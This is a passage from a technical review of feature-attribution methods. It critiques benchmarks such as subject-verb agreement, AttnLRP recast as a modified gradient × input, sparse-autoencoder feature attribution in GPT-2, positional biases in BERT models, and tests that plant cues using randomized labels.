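Results for BERT are not directly comparable with those for GPT-2 and Llama because its inputs average 30 tokens and theirs average 11. Arras and colleagues attribute the difference in length to the tokenizers, but the main reason is probably that BERT's input is the whole sentence, while the other models' input is only the part before the verb.

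The random control may also be too easy to beat. If there is only one misleading noun, a method that gives nouns the highest scores will always have the subject in its top two. Mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 for a subject in first place, ½ for second and so on, is a stricter measure. Ranking the two nouns first in random order would give an average of 0.75. The best results, 0.85 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 XL and 0.81 for AttnLRP on the smaller Llama, are less impressive compared with that figure, although it would be lower for sentences with more nouns.

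Errors in the ground truth also affect the scores. An earlier benchmark treated the first subject in each sentence as the correct answer, even when it belonged to another verb. ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank on GPT-2 small was about 0.60 in that benchmark and 0.81 with the correct subjects.

### AttnLRP as a modified gradient × input

Arras and colleagues also prove that AttnLRP equals gradient × input on a network with a few modified operations. The modifications change the gradients but leave every value in the network unchanged.

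Define the relevance of any unit $z$ as $R=z\,\partial f/\partial z$. For a linear layer $z_j=\sum_i z_iw_{ij}$, the chain rule gives

$$R_i=z_i\sum_j w_{ij}\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}=\sum_j\frac{z_iw_{ij}}{z_j}R_j$$

This is LRP's usual rule for weighted sums, so linear layers need no change. To split the relevance of a product $z_az_b$ equally, as AttnLRP does, the program computes half of the product normally and treats the other half as a constant:

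$$\hat z=\tfrac12 z_az_b+\big[\tfrac12 z_az_b\big]_{\text{constant}}$$

The value of $\hat z$ is still $z_az_b$, but its gradient with respect to $z_a$ is only $\tfrac12z_b$. Multiplying by $z_a$ gives

$$R_a=z_a\cdot\tfrac12z_b\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\hat z}=\tfrac12R$$

and the same holds for $z_b$. The softmax needs no change, because AttnLRP's rule for it is already gradient × input. An activation function $g(z)$ becomes $z$ times the constant $g(z)/z$, which passes relevance on unchanged.

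In normalization layers, the program treats the standard deviation as a constant, which prevents the cancellation described above. In the example at (3, 4), holding the length of the vector at 5 changes the gradient to (0.2, 0), and gradient × input becomes 0.6, the full output.

The modified version ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as existing AttnLRP software. It also avoids division by small numbers, so it doesn't need a stabilizing constant like the one that blanked out Hao's LRP scores.

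### Book titles instead of subjects

A method that finds grammatical subjects may not find other kinds of evidence. In *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, Serrano (2024) compared the gradient's L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of its entries) with gradient × input on three 7-billion-parameter language models. Serrano measured the fraction of tokens a reader must check, from the highest score down, before reaching a piece of evidence, so lower is better. The table shows results for the gradient norm, then for the random control.

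| Test | Llama 2 | Mistral | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, artificial sentences | 0.35, 0.53 | 0.32, 0.53 | 0.50, 0.54 |
| Agreement, sentences written by the model | 0.34, 0.44 | 0.21, 0.45 | 0.52, 0.41 |
| Main character of a named book | 0.34, 0.21 | 0.26, 0.15 | 0.38, 0.24 |

The artificial sentences, such as one about a senator's niece who hasn't descended most slopes, were much less predictable to the models than their own sentences. This barely changed which method Serrano would recommend. But in sentences that name a book and its main character, where the title is the evidence for the name, the gradient norm did worse than random on all three models.

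Serrano attributes this to the kind of evidence and shows that the longer sentences don't explain it. But the output being explained also changed. In the agreement tests it was the difference in score between two verb forms, while in the book test it was the score of a single name. Anything that makes names in general more likely at that point, such as the words "main character", could therefore get a high attribution score. Explaining the difference in score between the right name and another character's name would separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the changed output.

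### Features inside GPT-2

Attribution can also start from a model's internal features instead of its tokens. The sparse autoencoder that Xie and Al-Moubayed used approximates an activation vector of GPT-2 Small as a sum of features, most of them inactive:

$$z\approx b+\sum_i a_id_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction and $b$ is a constant vector. The researchers used 32,768 features from the seventh layer. They explained a separate classifier that predicts sentiment from these features, as they did when comparing SHAP scores with regression weights.

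One test with a known cause used 100 minimal pairs, sentences that differ by a single edit. The edit either deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence or added a clause such as "it was good" to a sentence that had none. GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" moved in the expected direction for 77% of deletions and 70% of insertions.

Features whose activation changed between the two sentences counted as correct, and randomly chosen other features counted as incorrect. AUROC is the probability that a correct feature scores higher than an incorrect one, so random scores give 0.5. SHAP scores for individual sentences reached an AUROC of 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions.

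Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion causes small changes in many features. The baseline is another likely cause. They used a mean baseline because about 87% of feature activations are zero. With a zero baseline, IG and gradient × (input − baseline) would give every inactive feature a score of zero. With a mean baseline, a feature that is active in 13% of sentences, always with a value of 1, scores $0.87w$ when active and $-0.13w$ when inactive, where $w$ is its weight in a linear classifier. Its score is therefore almost seven times as large in magnitude when an insertion switches it on as when a deletion switches it off.

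Using the original sentence as the baseline would solve this, but it would also make the test circular. In a linear classifier, only features that changed would have nonzero scores. Xie and Al-Moubayed rejected this baseline for that reason.

The result for insertions is also weaker than it looks, because SHAP scores averaged over other sentences reached 0.792 as well, although they contain no information about the sentence in question. The added clauses all have the same form, so they may activate many of the same features.

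The baseline also affects their other comparisons. They measure a feature's causal effect by setting the feature to zero, so removing an inactive feature has no effect. SHAP compares the same feature with its mean and can give it a nonzero score. An exact attribution may therefore disagree with the removal test only because the two use different baselines.

Attribution methods also have difficulty with absent signals in image models. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained image networks on photographs in which only one class had a watermark. Attribution methods often located the watermark better when it was present than when its absence determined the answer.

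### Preferences for positions and words

An attribution method that favours certain positions can seem accurate if the evidence tends to appear there. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested for this bias by training BERT and the newer ModernBERT on meaningless 20-token sequences with random labels. The models performed at chance level, as expected. A method without this bias would be equally likely to give its highest score to a token at any position.

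Kamp and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the distribution of top tokens was from uniform. The gradient had the strongest position preference in most cases. On random sequences of full stops and commas, its distance was 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, compared with 0.11 and 0.16 for IG. ModernBERT generally had weaker position preferences than BERT but stronger preferences for particular tokens.

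The experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that the preferences come from the attribution methods and not the networks. Random labels ensure that no position is useful for predicting the label, but a network can still be more sensitive to one position than another, and an accurate gradient would reflect that. Averaging over ten training runs removes effects specific to a single run, but not preferences that come from the architecture or earlier training.

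The second test used networks that had learned their task. Each input had three sentences, and either all or none of them described a cause and effect. Each set of three was tested in all six possible orders. BERT's top token appeared slightly more often in the last sentence. Again, this could be a property of BERT, since any one of the three sentences is enough to give the right answer.

Differences between methods on the same network are more informative. For texts about causes, the distance on ModernBERT was 0.11 for a version of SHAP but 0.01 for LIME, so the two can't both reflect the network's use of position in the same way. Bastings and colleagues inserted their cues at random positions, so a fixed position preference can't raise a method's precision. The agreement test lacks this protection because grammatical subjects have typical positions in a sentence.

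### Expected evidence and actual evidence

Zhou and colleagues object that agreement with human expectations shows only that an explanation is plausible, because a network can reach the right answer from evidence that no human would use. They also show that a network trained with a perfectly predictive cue may not rely on that cue alone. In an earlier test, the background of each photograph always indicated whether it showed a dog or a bird, and the researchers took the background as the ground truth. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those photographs was also accurate when it saw only the animal.

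Their remedy is to randomize the labels before planting the cue. If a program keeps each label with probability $r$ and flips it otherwise, a network that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r,1-r)$. With $r=\tfrac12$, accuracy well above 50% must come from the cue. The synthetic examples of Bastings and colleagues work the same way, because the cue's label is independent of the original text.

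Zhou and colleagues planted a cue in beer reviews by randomizing the labels, then changing every article to "the" in reviews with one label and to "a" in reviews with the other. An LSTM with attention reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have used the articles. Yet over 11 training runs, the articles received an average of 10.3% of the attention, little more than their 7.9% share of the words. Without the randomized labels, the low attention could have meant that the network was ignoring the articles.

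The agreement test does less to ensure that a model relies on the expected words. About 67% of the correct verbs are plural, so always choosing the plural would give 67% accuracy, and relying on the noun closest to the verb would often give the wrong answer. The models are 92% to 97% accurate, so they must use better evidence. But they may not rely on the subject alone, because "these" or an earlier verb can also show whether the subject is singular or plural, and BERT can read clues after the verb. Serrano counted some of these words as evidence, whereas Arras and colleagues counted only the subject, so a method scores lower on their test if it correctly credits "these".
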